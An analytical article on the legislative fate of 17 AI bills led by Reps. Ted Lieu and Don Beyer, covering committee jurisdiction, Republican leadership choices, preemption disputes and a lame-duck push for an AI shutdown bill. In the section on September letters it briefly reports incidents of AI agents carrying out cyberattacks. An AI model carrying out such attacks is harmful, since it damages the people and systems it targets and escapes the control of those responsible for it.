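Since 2023 the two have been leading sponsors of at least 17 AI bills. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracks science legislation, and its *Ted Lieu* includes several that got little attention. AIP doesn't distinguish a bill's leader from its partners, so its *Don Beyer* lists the CREATE AI Act under Beyer's name although Obernolte leads it. Beyer's own list of his AI bills, which Capitol Releases republished, adds the AI Environmental Impacts Act. In the table, (R) marks a Republican.

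| Bill | Leading sponsors | Furthest stage | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, 2023 | Lieu, Beyer, Ken Buck (R) | Introduced | Lapsed |
| National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223), 2023 | Lieu, Buck (R), Anna Eshoo | Introduced | Lapsed |
| Facial Recognition Act, 2023 | Lieu | Introduced | Lapsed |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 6881), 2023 | Beyer, Eshoo | Introduced | Lapsed |
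| Federal AI Risk Management Act (H.R. 6936), 2024 | Lieu, Beyer, Zach Nunn (R), Marcus Molinaro (R) | Introduced | Lapsed |
| AI Grand Challenges Act (H.R. 9475), 2024 | Lieu | Introduced | Lapsed |
| AI Development Practices Act (H.R. 9466), 2024 | Lieu | Approved in committee | Lapsed |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), 2024 | Jay Obernolte (R), Lieu | Approved in committee | Lapsed |
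| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), 2025 | Obernolte (R), Beyer | Approved in committee, 29–0 | Pending |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), 2025 | Lieu | Introduced | Pending |
| GUARDRAILS Act (H.R. 8031), 2026 | Beyer, Lieu, Doris Matsui, Sara Jacobs, April McClain Delaney | Introduced | Pending |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), 2026 | Beyer, Mike Lawler (R), Jacobs | Introduced | Pending |
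| American Leadership in AI Act, 2026 | Lieu, Obernolte (R) | Introduced | Pending |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act, 2026 | Lieu, Nunn (R), Beyer | Introduced | Pending |
| Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893), 2026 | Valerie Foushee, Beyer, James Moylan (R) | Approved in committee, 35–0 | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), 2026 | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran (R) | Introduced | Pending |
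| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Beyer | Introduced | Not enacted |

Of the 17, four won a committee's approval and none appears to have had a vote of the full House. At least ten had a Republican among their leading sponsors, including three of the four that got through committee. Having a Republican partner may have helped, but it was not enough to get most of those ten through committee.

Hearings are harder to count, because committees often hold them on a subject rather than on a particular bill. Committees can also vote on a bill without holding a hearing. According to Congress Docket (2024), H.R. 9497 went from introduction to committee approval in two days, with no hearing in between.

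Lieu and Beyer had more success with bills that other members led than with their own. Obernolte led two of the four bills that got through committee, and Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, led another. The possible exception is H.R. 9466, which AIP lists under Lieu's name.

### Did a Republican sponsor fare better?

The obvious explanation is that Lieu and Beyer were in the minority, since Republicans ran the House for all four years. In July 2026 Lieu complained that he could not "name a single law" from House Republican leaders that term with any guardrails on AI, according to his office. He overlooked the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent. But that law fits Lieu's broader point that the majority decides what passes, because Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led it and Melania Trump campaigned for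 it.

About three-quarters of the way through the 119th Congress, Legis1 reported that Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had complained that the committee had only just taken up its fourth Democratic-led bill. She also objected that Republicans had opposed Democratic proposals on young people's exposure to AI and on data centers when the committee approved ten AI bills that June.

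Republican sponsors have not done much better with similar bills. Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024 would have set up a federal center to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. It lapsed without a House vote, although he was in the majority and chaired the task force. Two years later the committee approved another Obernolte bill, which would write the existing federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

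The CREATE AI Act has been stuck for even longer. It would make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers computing power, data and software. The committee's Republican chair noted in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* that Eshoo led the bill in 2024 with Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. Axios (2024) reported that it was ready for a floor vote in both chambers that September, but it lapsed. Democrats controlled the Senate at the time and Joe Biden was president, so Republican control of the House cannot fully explain why the bill failed.

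The committee approved nine AI bills that month, including the NSF AI Education Act and the LIFT AI Act, which supports AI literacy in schools. It had to approve new versions of both in June 2026. It passed the new NSF AI Education Act 33–0, according to House Science Committee Republicans.

One bill from the 2024 group, which asks NIST to develop AI resources for small businesses, got further in a new version. The House passed it on February 23, 2026, and sent it to the Senate the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2025). The House vote came more than eight months after the committee vote.

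Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, the same day Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Republican-led bill was also still in committee in September.

Being in the minority clearly hurt Lieu and Beyer, but a Republican sponsor alone probably would not have saved most of their bills. Republican leaders' choices better explain why the bills failed. A bill approved 35–0 in committee would very likely pass under suspension of the rules, and the leaders could have passed several such bills in an afternoon.

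### Committees that could act and committees that didn't

All four approved bills went through the Science Committee. They dealt with research, technical standards and testing, and none would have imposed significant duties on private AI developers. Under H.R. 9466, NIST was to catalog and evaluate ways of describing an AI system's safety and security, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9466, the AI Development Practices Act* (2024). Rep. Foushee (2026) explained that H.R. 8893 would have NIST help develop standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content.

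Bills that would regulate companies usually go to other committees. Beyer's transparency bill went to Energy and Commerce, and Lieu's shutdown bill went to Homeland Security. Roll Call reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in June he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, for AI legislation, rather than to Obernolte. This was bad news for Lieu and Beyer, who don't sit on that committee. Trahan does, but the FRONTIER Act had not moved there either.

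Jurisdiction therefore mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the bills' content. The Science Committee could approve the bills it did partly because they were modest. Even there, the commission bill and the two risk management bills never got a vote, although the commission bill would only have paid for a study and the risk management bills would have regulated the government's own AI.

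Most of the 17 bills deal with research, standards or the government's own conduct. The main exceptions are the two transparency bills, the whistleblower bill and the Kill Switch Act. Of these, only the Kill Switch Act would let the government stop a dangerous model. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he wanted to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" law and "the Wild West". Lieu described his 2026 package as an attempt "to do something this term", according to *Rep. Ted Lieu's AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

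This caution would have limited what the bills achieved if enacted, but it doesn't explain why Congress failed to pass them, since modest bills should have been easier to pass. Lieu and Beyer could reasonably reply that a stricter bill would have had even less chance in a Republican House. The stronger criticism is that Lieu didn't propose a shutdown power until July 2026, when the Congress had little time left.

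### The White House, the companies and other Democrats

President Trump's likely veto was an obstacle to the GUARDRAILS Act, which LegisLetter's *H.R. 8031* (2026) called "a blunt response" to his executive order. White House opposition to the other bills is mostly speculation, because none reached his desk. The administration did prefer voluntary measures. Its June 2026 order asked companies for access to their models up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Republican leaders may have seen this as a reason to wait, but the Trump administration's preference cannot explain the failures of 2023 and 2024, when Biden was president.

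Lobbying is even harder to judge. Companies usually make their case before a chair schedules a markup, so a bill's official history won't show it. In public, the industry asked for a federal transparency rule to replace several state ones, and Beyer discussed his bill with developers while he was writing it. This lobbying tied federal rules to preemption, the issue Congress found hardest to agree on, though it didn't amount to opposition to all federal rules.

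Democrats disagreed about preemption too. On the day in June that Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, also opposed the draft's limits on state laws. Lieu, who co-leads the commission, tried to play down its statement, saying that it "only speaks for itself" and not for the party's leaders. A month later he praised Trahan and Obernolte for attempting a national framework, but still thought it "a little dangerous" to prevent states from going further.

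These divisions help explain why Congress didn't pass a broad frontier AI law in 2026, but not what happened to the research and standards bills, which Democrats on the Science Committee supported. Republicans were also divided, since their majority leader preferred to get a bill from someone other than Obernolte. In September, Allison Mollenkamp and Savannah Behrmann wrote in an article listed by Lieu's office that neither party had "coalesced around a legislative plan on AI".

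### The September 16 letters

Trahan and Beyer tried to get the leaders of both parties to act. On September 16, 2026, they and eight other members, including Lieu, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries. Seven of the ten were Democrats, and the three Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

Rep. Lori Trahan's announcement connected the letter to the Hugging Face breach and to new warnings from people at AI companies. The ten asked for "joint leadership on an urgent Congressional response" and described recent incidents as "warning shots". They wanted the House to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency immediately. They pointed out that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan bills and that others were ready for committees to consider. The request didn't require agreement on the FRONTIER Act or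 preemption, which probably made it easier for both Lieu and Obernolte to sign.

Lieu also led a more partisan letter that day with Trahan, Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats used the letter to ask Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. At a press conference, Beyer said that "many of us in both parties" wanted serious action before the break. He, Lieu, Trahan and Jacobs each said that developers' voluntary self-audits were not enough.

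Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead. He does not appear to have answered the bipartisan letter publicly. Jeffries and two other Democratic leaders argued for staying in session on September 17, but they had no power over the schedule, and the House went into recess.

The recess is the clearest case of Republican leaders choosing not to act. But seven more weeks in session might not have produced a law on frontier models, because Lieu had not endorsed the leading bipartisan bill. Votes on the bills that committees had already approved would have been more realistic. In another article collected on the website of Lieu's office, Ben Brody wrote that Congress had "essentially no path" to deal with AI's most serious risks before the election.

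### Five chief executives and a party framework

By the end of September, three House Democrats who lead their party's work on AI policy had written to five technology chief executives, demanding information about "the growing number of incidents" in which AI agents had carried out cyberattacks. The three were probably Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead the commission. Lieu's office listed an article about the letter on September 29.

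The companies could legally ignore them. In the House, only committees have the power to demand documents, and Republicans controlled the committees. In January a Democratic chair could ask the same questions and seek a subpoena if a company refused.

The answers could also help with the framework that the three are writing for Jeffries through the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. By June the commission had spent months consulting companies, unions, academics and civil society groups. Lieu then promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year". The framework does not appear to have come out by early December.

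Democratic committee chairs won't have to follow the framework, but it could save them time. If Democrats agree in advance on questions such as whether states may set stricter rules than the federal ones and which department should handle emergencies, the committees can start with a text that most of their members already support. Lieu is well placed to find those compromises, but he is also writing his own testing and disclosure bill and has not explained how it will fit with the framework.

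### What a caucus chair can do for a bill

The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Four days after the election, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that incoming Democrats were already preparing many rules for the technology industry. Their bills will compete with one another for committee time.

Lieu will be better placed than most to influence which ones advance. House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation on November 18, and Broadband Breakfast ranked the post fourth in the party's House leadership. His current post, vice chair, also ranks fourth, because a party that wins the majority adds a Speaker above its other leaders. The change is still a promotion, since he will belong to the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

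The caucus chair runs the meetings of all House Democrats and helps shape the party's message. Lieu can put AI on the agenda, find out which members object to a bill and bring rival sponsors together. He can also make his case directly to the Speaker and the majority leader. If the Homeland Security Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee both wanted to control a shutdown bill, he could help them divide the work before the dispute delayed the bill for months.

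Lieu won't be able to order markups or floor votes, which will still be up to the committee chairs and the leaders above him. A Democratic chair could ignore a bill from a member of the leadership, but would probably hesitate to do so. The post also gives Lieu no power over the Senate or the president.

A caucus chair has to represent Democrats who want to ban superintelligence as well as those who worry about holding back American companies, so Lieu may have to put less effort into his own bills. Some Republicans may also be less willing to co-sponsor a bill with one of the Democrats' leaders.

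Beyer will be in the majority for the first time since ChatGPT's release made AI a major issue in Congress, and he can ask Democratic committee chairs to take up his transparency bill. Saxena reported that Lieu expects Democratic control to bring more AI hearings and votes.

### The lame-duck push

Lieu has wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before January. On November 9 he told Bloomberg Government that it was "a common sense idea" that Congress could enact in the lame-duck session, and he was still promoting it on December 1. As of late November, the bill remained in the Homeland Security Committee.

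Republican leaders could bring the bill to a vote of the full House under suspension of the rules, without waiting for that committee. Negotiators could instead add it to the delayed defense bill. That would avoid a separate vote, but it would still need the agreement of Republican leaders and of senators who have not yet voted on the idea.

Moran's support makes a deal more plausible. Some Republicans might also prefer a narrow shutdown law now to a broader Democratic bill next year. But they have little reason to hurry, because Democrats will still need Trump's signature in January. It is still unclear which incidents and companies the bill covers, and that gives cautious members another reason to wait.
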